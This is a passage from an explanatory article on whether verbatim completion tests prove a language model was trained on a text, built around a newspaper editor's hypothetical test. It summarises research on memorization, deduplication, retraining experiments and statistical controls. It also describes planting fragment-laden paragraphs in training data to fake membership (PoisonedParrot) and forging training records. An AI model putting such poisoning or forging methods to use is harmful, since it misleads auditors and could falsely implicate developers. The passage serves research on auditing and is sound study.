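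Several reprints may well survive. Ettinger and colleagues had to split the 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and run MinHash on each part separately. If the flood article and its forty reprints fell into those parts at random, about 23 parts would contain at least one version, and one would remain in each. A last stage removed repeated strings of 500 bytes or more (roughly 85 English words), again within separate parts of the collection. The Sixth Amendment passage has about 240 characters, so quotations of that length pass through all three stages.

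### Repeated text is the easiest to complete

Language models reproduce repeated text disproportionately often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a sequence that occurs 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that occurs once. They also found that existing methods for detecting memorized sequences did little better than chance on sequences without duplicates.

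Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorization but does not eliminate it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, trained one model on the web collection C4, a second on C4 without near-duplicate documents and a third on C4 without repeated 50-token strings. Both kinds of deduplication made memorization less likely. Carlini and colleagues later tested these models on strings that had been frequent in the original C4 and confirmed the reduction, but they argue that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies. Reasonable definitions of a duplicate also differ, so text that is unique under one definition may be repeated under another.

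The passages a model completes are therefore a biased sample of those tested. Suppose the Gazette tests 1,000 articles, of which 990 occur once in the training data and 10 occur ten times. If the ratio Kandpal and colleagues measured applied to these tests, the 10 repeated articles would account for about 91% of the verbatim outputs. Most of the Gazette's successes would then come from reprinted articles, for which the claim about the source is weakest.

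### Short matches in ordinary writing

Models also produce strings from the web in response to ordinary requests. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google tasks such as writing a travel blog post or a tutorial. They measured the share of each answer that lay within an exact match of at least 50 characters in 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. The average ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. It reached 27% for encyclopedia-style articles.

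To see how much of this is coincidence, they ran the same search on human writing that appeared after the models' training ended: short stories and explanations from the discussion site Reddit, and film reviews from IMDb. The median share was zero for all three, so more than half of the human texts contained no 50-character match. The models' higher figures are therefore not just a property of English. The average for film reviews was above 7%, but some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews that matched the web text almost completely, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews on other sites.

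Memorization of particular documents explains only part of the difference. When Aerni and colleagues asked for news articles, the overlap for events after the models' training ended was still a little over half as high as for events that the training data could have covered. Stock phrases are one likely cause of this remaining overlap. The matching strings included "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" and a much more distinctive fragment about the frequency of microwaves that appears on only a handful of web pages. Under a small language model, the matching snippets were only slightly more predictable than the others, with medians of about 8.1 and 8.5 bits of surprise per token.

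Longer matches are rarer. Almost every text, human or machine-written, contained a 30-character string that also occurs on the web. About 2.5% of the models' answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. A 50-token suffix is roughly 150 to 200 characters long, so a full-length completion is much longer than the matches models usually produce by accident, while a 50-character match is not.

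However, no length guarantees that a string is unique. The longest match for each model usually contained program code. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, reproduced 1,024 characters of instructions for setting up a web server, and many tutorials repeat some standard code of this kind. Aerni and colleagues consider the line between common phrases and memorized text fuzzy in practice.

A tester can do better than a fixed threshold by counting how often a passage occurs. Xu and colleagues built a public search tool that counts the occurrences of a string in seconds across 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl collections from early 2025. Before running any completion test, the editor could use it to pick passages that appear on only one page. The tool finds exact strings, so it would miss a reprint that replaced "brown" with "muddy" unless the editor also searched for the words on either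 side.

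## Training experiments: removing a text and training the model again

The editor of the Harbour Gazette can use a search tool to count the web pages that carry the flood article, but the count doesn't show whether a model needed any of those pages to complete the article. Researchers can find out by training a model, deleting a passage from its training data, training a second model on the rest and repeating the completion test. If the second model still completes the passage, the deleted copies were not necessary. Retraining a commercial model would cost too much, so these experiments use small models.

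### Deleting 150,000 passages

The Sixth Amendment passage comes from an experiment of this kind, which Liu and colleagues ran on a large set of passages at once. They drew 33.6 billion tokens at random from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and trained four models of the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2. The models had between 304 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each model, the researchers followed four steps:

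1. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every document in its training data, and kept each opening whose next 25 tokens it reproduced exactly under greedy decoding.
2. They deleted every 50-token window of the data that shared a run of n tokens with any of these openings. They did this separately for n = 50, 20, 10 and 5.
3. They trained a new model from scratch on each reduced collection.
4. They gave the new model the same 25-token prefixes and counted the openings it still completed.

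The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 openings before any deletion. After retraining, the results were:

| Deletion rule | Data kept | Openings still completed | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 99.95% | 40.1% | about 60,700 |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% | about 12,100 |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% | about 3,900 |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% | about 1,650 |

The number of completed openings grew with model size, from 76,648 for the smallest model to 175,813 for the largest, which fits Carlini and colleagues' finding that larger models memorize more. The share that survived deletion changed much less. Under the exact rule, it was 48% for the smallest model and 40% to 41% for the other three. Under the 5-token rule, it fell slowly with size, from 1.8% to 1.0%.

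### What the retrained models could still complete

Liu and colleagues printed about twenty randomly chosen survivors for each rule. Under the exact rule, many are passages that exist in several slightly different versions, like the Sixth Amendment, or standard wording with one part that changes from page to page. For example, the genealogy site AncientFaces has a page for each surname, all with the same sentences about joining its community. Deleting the Mienert-barth page left the pages for other surnames in the data, so the retrained model learned the sentences from those pages and took the name from the prefix.

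A model can even reproduce wording that no remaining copy contains in full. Suppose the forty reprints of the flood article each contain one error, each in a different place. At any position, at least 39 of the 40 copies match the Gazette, so the model probably ranks the Gazette's word highest. Greedy decoding would then reproduce the original, although an exact search of the training data would find no copy of it. But if all forty reprints had "muddy" instead of "brown", the model would probably write "muddy" and fail the exact test.

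The 20-token rule left fewer such passages, but one that remained was the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Any copy still in the data must have differed from the deleted passage at least once in every 20 tokens. That is plausible because many modern copies change the capital letters of the eighteenth-century text. Another remaining passage came from a table about Wampsville, New York. The prefix gave the village's total area as 1.0 square miles, and the model supplied the figure in square kilometres and then repeated both numbers for the land area. Many small places have similar tables, so the model needed only the format and a common conversion.

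Almost all the completions that survived the 5-token rule continue a visible pattern. The model continued the ten times table, a numbered list of exam questions, the days of a week in December and an alphabetical index to a legal glossary. The rule had deleted every training window containing a five-token run from that index, such as "C - D - E", so the model must have learned the alphabet from lists with other punctuation.

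One completion that survived the 5-token rule depended on facts as well as a pattern. Given a prefix with the presidential terms of George Washington and John Adams, the model continued with Thomas Jefferson and James Madison and gave the correct years for both. No text left in the data shared five consecutive tokens with that list, so the model had put it together from pages that gave the same facts in another form. Liu and colleagues found no surviving completion that they would call creative, meaning one that neither reconstructed similar text nor continued a recognisable pattern.

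They also tried to measure the shift from remembered text to patterns. They tested the survivors on GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on different data, and on a model they had trained on other parts of FineWeb-Edu, and counted how many each could complete. They also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each survivor continued a pattern. All three measures rose as the deletion rule became stricter. The researchers acknowledge that none of them cleanly separates remembered text from patterns. For example, two models trained on different data may both complete the Constitution because both memorized it.

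### How a page template passes the test

One template appears under three of the four rules. A site that hosts slide shows begins each page with "Presentation on theme:" and the slide show's title in quotation marks. A dash follows, then "Presentation transcript:" and the first lines of the slides, which usually repeat the title.

One of these pages was for a slide show called "MAKING BOOKS WITH CHILDREN Picture It! Publish It! Read It!". The 25-token prefix ended with the closing quotation mark, so it contained the complete title. To pass, the model had to produce the dash and the two fixed words, which it could learn from any other page on the site, and then copy the title from the prefix.

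The unusual words in the passage are all in the prefix, and given those words, the suffix is easy to predict. If the model gave each of the 25 suffix tokens a probability of 99%, it would produce the whole suffix 78% of the time without having been trained on the page. So if a tester chose the passage for its unusual title and split it after 25 tokens, a correct completion would not be evidence that the model was trained on this page, even though very few other pages could contain that title.

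The length of the fixed wording explains which rules matched the template. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the opening up to the first quotation mark is five tokens long. The 10-token and 20-token rules could not match it, so they left the site's other pages in the data unless a longer run happened to match. The 5-token rule deleted the openings of all of them. The printed samples are consistent with this explanation, as the template accounts for 2 of 20 survivors under the exact rule, 4 of 20 under the 20-token rule, 9 of 20 under the 10-token rule and none of 21 under the 5-token rule. Its share rose from the exact rule to the 10-token rule because the stricter rules removed other kinds of survivors faster.

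### What the 40% is a share of

The 40% is a share of the passages that the first model had already completed, so it doesn't estimate how often a model completes texts it wasn't trained on. Liu and colleagues started from the openings that a model reproduced most easily, which tend to have many near-duplicates or predictable wording. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the collection held about 34 million documents, and the first model completed the openings of only about 0.45% of them.

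Using document openings also raised the number of templates, because web pages tend to begin with titles, menus, citations and site descriptions. A passage from the middle of the flood article would be ordinary prose. The suffix was only 25 tokens long, half the length in a typical completion test, so a model had less text to reproduce.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 100-token openings, of which the 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 88,803. They say that the survivors looked similar. One was a citation for a study guide to *Romeo and Juliet*. The survival rates they print for 100-token openings are identical to those for 50-token openings. This is probably a copying error, so the 100-token rates are best left uncited.

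Retraining also has a random element, so two models trained on the same data from different starting points do not memorize exactly the same passages. The second model may have failed to complete some openings for this reason and not because of the deletion. The 40% may therefore understate how many passages a model could complete without an exact copy.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) combined ten experiments in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2. One repeated the exact-copy deletion with 1,000 sequences, many of them licences and other boilerplate, again split into 25 tokens of prefix and 25 of suffix. The model completed 74.4% of the sequences without having seen them verbatim, compared with 40% in the previous experiment. The difference probably reflects the choice of sequences and the larger amount of training data,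 210 billion tokens, which leaves more altered copies behind. Both experiments show that deleting exact copies is a weak way to stop a model from completing a text, but neither figure is a general error rate for completion tests.

### How many copies a model needs

If a model could memorize a passage from a single copy, it might complete the passage even if the developer had collected only the Gazette's page. Earlier experiments had cast doubt on memorization from a single copy. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) sampled 5,000 sequences from the training data of the Pythia models and counted how often each one occurred. Of the sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples.

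They then read the remaining 6%, which seemed to be cases of memorization from very few copies. They classified 54% of these as templates whose changeable part was usually in the prompt, 21% as variants of other texts that differed in spacing or punctuation, 17% as number sequences or repetitions, and 8% as common patterns combined in a way the prompt specified. Either the search had missed altered copies, or the model had not memorized the sequence. In the second case, a version of the model saved before training reached the sequence could already produce it. Liu and colleagues later found similar kinds of text among their remaining texts, although the two groups used different models and training data.

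Counting copies can miss some, so Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures. They collected passages published after the Pythia training data was assembled and checked that none shared 50 or more characters with that data. They inserted a passage into one batch, the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update, and continued training for 200 batches. They then prompted the model with text from the passage and looked for the longest stretch it would reproduce.

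With 128 examples in a batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens, partway through the 200 batches. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the passages, it reproduced about 5, which suggests that it got some of the 12 right because ordinary text is predictable. Larger batches weakened the effect, and Pythia's developers had used batches of 1,024. Huang and colleagues concluded that models of this size are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage after seeing it once.

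Their repeated-exposure experiments also show that a model can fill gaps in what it has memorized. They trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether the training data included the inserted passages. Of 2,000 tokens that the model trained with the passages reproduced from memorized passages, the model trained without them predicted about a quarter correctly. A verbatim completion can therefore be partly recall and partly ordinary prediction, which helps explain how Liu's models rebuilt passages from incomplete copies.

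These results are consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that a single inserted copy was barely detectable. They don't establish a minimum number of copies for commercial models, which have far more than 6.9 billion parameters and may be trained on the same collection several times, as GPT-2 was.

### Separating memorized text from predictable text

The texts still reproduced under the 5-token rule raise the question of whether reproducing a text is evidence of memorization at all. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that reproduction doesn't prove memorization. A model that can add will answer a sum correctly even if it has never seen that sum, and somebody who tries enough prompts can get a model to output almost any string.

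They propose a measure that subtracts what a good model would know anyway. It compares the model under test with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language:

memorized bits = log₂ [ max(P(text | model), P(text | reference)) / P(text | reference) ]

If the flood article's suffix has 50 bits of surprise under the reference model and a probability of one half, or 1 bit, under the model being tested, the tested model has memorized 49 bits of it. If both models can do the sum and give its answer the same probability, the measure is zero.

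To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. They increased the amount of data until the memorized total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They then trained models on real text and compared the loss on the training text with the loss on held-out text. The models memorized text until they reached their capacity. Given more text than that, they memorized less of each text and relied more on general patterns. At about this point, the loss on held-out text shows double descent, improving a second time after getting worse.

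At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 1.6-billion-parameter model in Liu's experiment could hold about 5.8 billion bits, or 0.17 bits for each of its 33.6 billion training tokens. That is far too little to store the average text, so the model can't complete most passages from memory. But storing 50 bits for each of the 151,598 completed openings would take only about 0.13% of the capacity. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have been trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average text was included. This prediction is compatible with a model completely memorizing a much smaller number of heavily repeated texts.

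The measure also depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more data, including everything the smaller model had seen. That larger model would probably have memorized the Sixth Amendment. The measure would then show little or no memorization in the smaller model, even though it had learned the wording from copies in its training data. Treating widely copied text as general knowledge in this way is misleading when the question is whether a text was in the training data, because widely copied texts are the most likely to have been there.

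### Whether a near-duplicate is a member

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues dispute the conclusion, which they attribute to both Liu and Morris, that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They argue that neither group removed near-duplicates of training data from the texts it treated as non-members, although their own definition counts a text as a member if the data contain a near-copy. On this view, a model that completes a passage from the Constitution after the exact copies were deleted has still memorized the Constitution, from the near-copies that remain.

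Their objection holds for the exact rule, which leaves every altered copy in place, but not for the 5-token rule. Five edits to a 50-token passage leave at least 45 tokens unchanged, in at most six stretches. At least one stretch must therefore have 8 or more tokens, so the 5-token rule will delete the copy. By the same arithmetic, the 5-token rule is certain to delete copies with up to nine edits, the 10-token rule those with up to four, and the 20-token rule those with at most one.

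In their own near-verbatim tests, Cooper and colleagues allow up to five edits in 50 tokens. By that standard, the roughly 1,650 openings that remained after the 5-token rule were non-members, yet a model still completed them. But these are the lists and counting exercises, whose suffixes are easy to predict. They justify discarding predictable passages from a test, but they don't weaken the argument that a long and surprising match is evidence of training.

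Near-duplicates probably explain much of the 40% under the exact rule, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much. The stricter rules also deleted pages that shared only a stock sentence with an opening the model completed, so the fall from 40% to 2.6% reflects the removal of both copies and boilerplate.

Liu and colleagues claim less than their critics suggest. They report that completions and membership mostly go together, and they attribute the exceptions to altered copies or overly simple text. They criticize overlap rules, which classified the Sixth Amendment passage as a non-member even though any reader would say the model had been trained on it. They don't think a better measure of similarity would solve the problem, because any definition that compares one text with another ignores what a model can assemble from many sources, such as a sentence built from a thousand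 surname pages and a name in the prompt.

The definition that Cooper and colleagues propose also has problems with boilerplate. The notice at the foot of the Gazette's site differs from other newspapers' notices only in the name. If the name is two or three tokens long and appears once, all these notices are within five edits of one another, so the Gazette's notice counts as a member whenever any other newspaper's notice was in the training data. The problem is worse for privacy auditors. Two sentences that give two people's phone numbers may differ by only a token or two, so one person's number would count as a member because another person's was in the data.

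The same difficulty affects the comparison they recommend, which tests a passage against similar text that the model can't have seen. A notice from a newspaper founded after training ended would be a natural comparison for the Gazette's notice. A model would complete both easily, which correctly suggests that the completion reveals little about the Gazette. But their definition counts the new notice as a member because it resembles older ones, and their conditions exclude members from the comparison.

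Experimenters who need texts that are absent from the training data have to settle for a practical limit on overlap. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of released OLMo 2 training data for any run of 40 words shared with the texts meant to be unseen. It replaced 156 texts that failed the check, and acknowledges that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. The search could miss even an exact quotation of a 50-token passage, which is about 37 words.

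### What the two definitions mean for the editor

The strict and near-verbatim rules can give different answers about whether a text was in the training data. If the data contain only reprints of the flood article with small errors, a perfect completion is a false positive under the strict rule and a correct result under the near-verbatim one. The near-verbatim answer is more useful to an editor who wants to know whether the model learned from the Gazette's reporting, but it requires a stated tolerance and a check that the changed words are not the ones that matter.

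Nik Khah suggests that membership should not be a yes-or-no question. Developers of web-scale models rarely include a text either once or not at all, so he treats membership as a dose, measured by the number of copies in the data. This fits the experiments of Huang and colleagues, where the number of repetitions determined how much a model could recite. The measure is harder to use in a dispute, because the editor can't count copies in a secret collection.

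Under either definition, a completion doesn't show that the text came from the Gazette's page. The strict definition allows that altered copies could have produced the completion, and the near-verbatim definition counts those copies as members regardless of their source. Liu's experiment removed every exact copy, and the model still completed 40% of the passages. Removing only the Gazette's page is a far smaller deletion, so it should leave at least as many completions intact.

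A completion test can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to check whether a developer has honoured a deletion request. Researchers on unlearning generally treat retraining without the unwanted text as the ideal result, and Liu and colleagues retrained in this way. Suppose the developer removes the Gazette's page and every identical copy, then retrains from scratch. When the editor repeats the test, the model may complete the flood article as before, and the editor would be wrong to conclude that the developer had kept the page.

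## Fine-tuning experiments: teaching a model a text from fragments and altered copies

In the retraining experiments, models could still complete many deleted passages because altered copies had accidentally stayed in the data. Liu and colleagues also tried to produce this effect on purpose. They chose texts that the models had not been trained on, fine-tuned the models only on altered copies, and tested whether the models could complete the originals. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small amount of new data, which takes far less computation than training a model from scratch.

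### Three ways to alter a text

The models were versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The three main target texts were an excerpt from a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about tokens, and part of a Google blog post about its quantum chip Willow. Each was about 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens. According to the researchers, the texts were too recent to be in Gemma 2's training data and extremely unlikely to be in Qwen 2.5's.

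The researchers used each of three methods to make up to 2,000 altered copies of each text. The table shows each method applied to six words from the Harbour Gazette's flood article, "customs house stood in brown water", counting each word as one token. A dot stands for a random token, drawn afresh each time.

| Method | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping pieces | customs house stood · · · | · · stood in brown · | · · · · brown water |
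| Replaced tokens | customs house stood · brown water | customs · stood in brown · | · house stood in · water |
| Switched case | cUStoms hoUSe STood In brOWn waTEr | CustOMs HouSE stoOD iN BRown WAteR | cuSTomS HOuse sTOod IN bROwn WaTer |

In the top row, each copy keeps one piece of up to three tokens, and neighbouring pieces overlap by one token. In the middle row, random tokens break up the text so that no more than three consecutive original tokens remain. In the bottom row, each letter switches case with a fixed probability.

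Switching the case of letters changes the tokens because a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, treats capital and small letters as different characters. The word "string" is one token in Gemma 2's fixed vocabulary, but "sTRIng" isn't in the vocabulary and is split into three. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the sentence "This is a string, or is it?" has nine tokens, and a version with some letters switched has thirteen. The longest run the two versions share is two tokens, the comma and "or". An overlap rule that compares tokens therefore finds almost nothing in common, although a person reads the same sentence in both.

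### What the models could complete

The researchers gave each fine-tuned model the first half of the text and let it continue under greedy decoding. They counted a completion as successful if its edit similarity to the real second half was above 90%, meaning the edits needed to correct it numbered less than a tenth of its length. For a 500-character second half, that allows almost 50 wrong characters, so many successes may be near-verbatim rather than exact.

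Most models fine-tuned on overlapping 25-token pieces of a text could not complete it, and only some of those fine-tuned on 100-token pieces could. Changing the amount of overlap made little difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the padding, since a 250-token copy containing a 25-token piece is 90% random tokens.

Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, completed Karpathy's post verbatim after training on copies in which each token had a 50% chance of replacement. Greedy decoding helps explain this, as it does for the forty reprints that each had a different error. About half the copies have the original token at any position, and the random tokens in the others nearly all differ from one another, so the original is the most common. Random sampling could do much worse. If the model gave each original token a probability of 50%, the chance of sampling all 125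 tokens of the post's second half correctly would be about 2 in 10^38. An undamaged prefix may make the model give the original tokens higher probabilities, which would raise that chance.

In most settings, the models also learned the text from copies with switched letter case, though the researchers ignored case when scoring these completions. The models had learned the scrambled capitals along with the words. When the copies had both replaced tokens and a 90% chance of each letter switching case, one model continued the Willow text almost entirely in capitals, which a case-sensitive completion test would count as a failure. Learning from copies with both changes was harder for the models than learning from copies with either change alone.

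Larger models generally did better with the same copies and needed fewer training steps. In most settings, fewer than 1,000 copies were enough, or about 30 updates of 32 copies each. Case switching also worked on another news article, about Taylor Swift.

Whether the copies share a run of n tokens with the original depends on n. Replacing every second token leaves no two original tokens side by side, but the reported results come from a version that replaces tokens at random. In 2,000 copies of a 250-token text, with each token replaced half the time, about 30 copies would by chance keep a run of at least 13 original tokens. A 13-token rule would then count the text as a member, while a 50-token rule would not. Leaving out those 30 copies would probably change the results little. However, the 100-token pieces that sometimes worked are long enough that even a 50-token rule would count the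 text as a member.

Rules based on edit distance can also miss the altered copies. If half the tokens are random, a 50-token passage is about 25 edits from the original, so Cooper and colleagues' definition, which accepts copies within a chosen distance, would count the text as a non-member unless the tolerance were about that large. The switched-case copies are easier to catch because they are identical to the original once both are converted to lower case.

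### Fragments in ordinary sentences

Short fragments can teach a model a passage if the text around them is fluent. In *PoisonedParrot*, Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) studied how someone could plant text in training data to falsely accuse a developer of copying. They took every run of three to seven consecutive words from a 32-word passage in a recent book and had a language model write ordinary paragraphs, each containing one of these runs word for word. These paragraphs made up 2% of a fine-tuning set of about 40,000 samples, which contained no other text from the book.

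Suppose someone splits "customs house stood in brown water" into overlapping three-word runs and puts each run in a different paragraph. The runs would be "customs house stood", "house stood in", "stood in brown" and "in brown water". A model that learns which word follows each pair can link them into the full phrase, although no paragraph contains it. Longer runs worked better in the experiments, probably because a longer context leaves fewer plausible next words. Even a seven-word run is only about ten tokens, so a rule that requires a 13-token match would miss it.

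After training on these paragraphs, Meta's Llama 7B produced text about as close to the passage as it did after training on 30 exact copies. With seven-word runs, each run would have occurred about 30 times in the planted paragraphs. But this test was easier to pass than a normal completion test, because the researchers gave the model the first quarter of the passage, sampled 10,000 continuations and scored the closest one. Models trained without the planted paragraphs did much worse with the same number of tries, and using the average score instead of the best did not change the conclusion.

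Several differences could explain why fragments worked here and mostly failed for Liu and colleagues. The passage here was much shorter, the surrounding text was fluent instead of random, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, was 50 times higher. Neither group tested these differences one at a time, so the experiments don't show which mattered most.

The planted paragraphs also made four membership inference tests much less reliable. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues set each test's threshold so that it correctly classified the target passage as a non-member, then counted how many real training texts the test still identified. The tests identified between 71.5% and 90.1% of them without planted text, but only between 1.6% and 9.1% with seven-word fragments. With the fragments, the passage therefore looked more like training data than over 90% of the texts the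 model had actually been trained on.

Goldfish loss, a defence against memorization, did not stop the attack. It leaves some tokens out of the calculation that updates the model, so that the model never learns a passage in full. In a common setting, the preceding 13 tokens determine which tokens it skips, so it skips the same ones in every exact copy of a passage. In the planted paragraphs, different words precede each fragment, so a word skipped in one paragraph is included in another. Liu and colleagues' results with replaced tokens point to the same weakness.

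### How much an altered copy counts

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) compared the effect of training on altered copies of a passage with that of training on exact copies. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin for each one to decide whether to train a model further on it and altered copies of it. They then measured how well a membership test distinguished the included passages from the others, and calculated how many exact copies would have given the same result. If ten altered copies have the effect of six exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

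| Altered copy of a 100-token passage | Share of an exact copy's effect |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 20-token pieces with one random token between them | 0.83 |
| 20-token pieces with ten random tokens between them | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered through the training data | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The ranges for replaced tokens cover four models with roughly one to three billion parameters. The other rows come from one of them, GPT-Neo 1.3B. If each of the forty reprints of the flood article had changed 10% of its tokens, together they would have about the same effect as 24 to 26 exact copies, assuming the effects add up the same way for ordinary articles.

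Paraphrases did little to help the models memorize the original text, though those that shared more of its wording helped more. The models were therefore mostly learning the words rather than the meaning. A rewritten news report of the same flood would teach a model much less of the Gazette's wording than a sloppy transcript would.

The membership test detects a rise in probability, which is a weaker result than reproducing a passage. This may explain why scattered pieces have a clear effect here, while Liu and colleagues' models mostly failed to complete texts from pieces. For copies with replaced tokens, Shilov and colleagues also measured approximate extraction under greedy decoding and found a similar pattern.

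They then looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens from which its developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They selected 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the collection for close variants. Extrapolating to the whole collection, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits. When they simulated removing copies that shared a 50-token run with the original, about 2,500 copies within 20 edits remained. One source of such copies is a set of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which use nearly the same template with different names and figures. The researchers chose heavily repeated text, so these numbers don't apply to a typical news article.

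### Whether the text was in the data after all

One can object that these experiments hid the target text in the data instead of leaving it out, since making the altered copies required the original, and together the copies contain all its words in order. Liu and colleagues accept this, and note that cutting a text into pieces just too short for an overlap rule also requires the whole text. They conclude that a definition of membership based on n-grams is easy to get around, because it doesn't cover information that enters through how someone builds the training data.

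A completion in these experiments is therefore a false positive under many overlap rules, even though the training data did contain the text in some form. Liu's slides reproduce a draft of the paper, which describes completion as strong evidence of membership in this broader sense, but not a guarantee that an n-gram rule would also count the text as a member. Completion is not evidence of where the text came from, since whoever scrambled it could have copied it from a reprint.

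Liu and colleagues compare their alterations to changes that occur on the web, where people quote excerpts and transcripts contain misspelled words or lack punctuation and capitals. If readers reposted different paragraphs of the flood article with different typing errors, a model could in principle recover the Gazette's wording from them. But the experiments used hundreds of altered copies of one text, concentrated in a short period of training. A local news story will rarely have that many copies, and they would be scattered among billions of other texts. The effect is more plausible for speeches, laws, scripture and song lyrics, which many people copy imperfectly.

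### The comparison with forged training records

Liu and colleagues compare their method with forging, in which a developer produces a false record of how it trained a model. A training record lists the batch of examples used for each update and includes saved versions of the model. An auditor can repeat an update and check that it leads from one saved version to the next. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that a different batch can give almost the same update, because each update depends on an average over the batch. A developer could therefore replace every batch that contained the Gazette's article and present a record that omits the article. Thudi and colleagues conclude that such a record can't formally prove that a text was absent from training.

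An auditor can detect the forgeries that exist so far. Even a genuine record doesn't reproduce perfectly, because different hardware and software round numbers differently. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these errors and found that those of forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who knows the normal error size could therefore reject the forged record. They also argue that finding a different batch with exactly the same update may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

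A forger would imitate a training update to deny having trained on a text. Liu and colleagues' method imitates an output, which a false accuser could use to make it look as if a developer had trained on the text. Forgers can draw their replacement batches from ordinary data, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their retraining experiments with ordinary data did not achieve the equivalent for outputs. They leave open whether ordinary text not derived from the target could make a model recite the target.

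## Comparison with texts the model cannot have seen

The editor of the Harbour Gazette can't retrain a commercial model without the flood article. But the editor can run the same completion test on negative controls, which are texts the model can't have seen, such as articles the Gazette published after the model's training ended. The results show how often the model completes texts it wasn't trained on. Cooper concedes that clean controls are hard to find but considers them feasible for books, because authors keep publishing new ones.

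Many studies have run controls as an informal check and reported that the model completed few of them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues use the controls to set the score a passage must beat to count as memorized. They apply this method to short Wikipedia passages and to whole books.

### A test with a chosen error rate

For short passages they use a conformal test, which ranks scores instead of assuming anything about how the scores are spread. The tester follows five steps:

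1. Choose a false-positive rate, such as 1%, and fix the model, the decoding method, the way of cutting passages and the score. The score can be the generation probability, or simply 1 for a completed passage and 0 for any other.
2. Collect N controls that the model can't have seen. They should come from the same source as the passage under test and have the same length and format.
3. Score the passage and the controls with the same procedure.
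4. Calculate p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1).
5. Claim that the model memorized the passage if p is no larger than the chosen rate. Otherwise, claim nothing.

Suppose the editor has 199 control articles published after the model was trained and scores each by the probability the model assigns to its 50-token suffix. If three of them score at least as high as the flood article, p is 4/200, or 2%. The editor can then claim memorization if the chosen false-positive rate was 5%, but not if it was 1%. If no control scores as high, p is 1/200, or 0.5%, the lowest value possible with 199 controls. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

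If the editor compares the Gazette's page notice with 199 notices from newer newspapers and 120 of them score at least as high, p is about 60%, so the editor makes no claim of training use.

The formula works because, if the model had not seen the flood article, the article would be one of 200 unseen articles. Its score would be equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top four 2% of the time. Counting ties against the passage can only make false claims of training use rarer.

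This reasoning assumes that an unseen passage would be interchangeable with the controls, which statisticians call exchangeability. The editor must choose the controls by the same rule that picked the passage. Comparing the paper's most quoted story with ordinary council reports would break this condition. The editor must also settle the whole procedure before looking at any scores. Zhang and colleagues argued that outsiders can't measure the false-positive rate because newer texts differ from older ones, and the conformal test doesn't remove that objection. It gives an exact rate for texts like the controls, but the tester still has to justify the claim that the passage is like them.

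The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of controls the editor could have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate lies between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of the possible sets, and it exceeds the target for 44% of them. The guarantee covers only one passage at a time, so an editor who tests 1,000 unseen passages at a 1% rate should expect about ten false claims. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of passages. With 5,000 controls, it can keep the chance of any false claim to 5% for at most 250 passages.

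### Ten tokens against fifty

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data anyone can search. They drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data end, and another 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They used 50-token prefixes with suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

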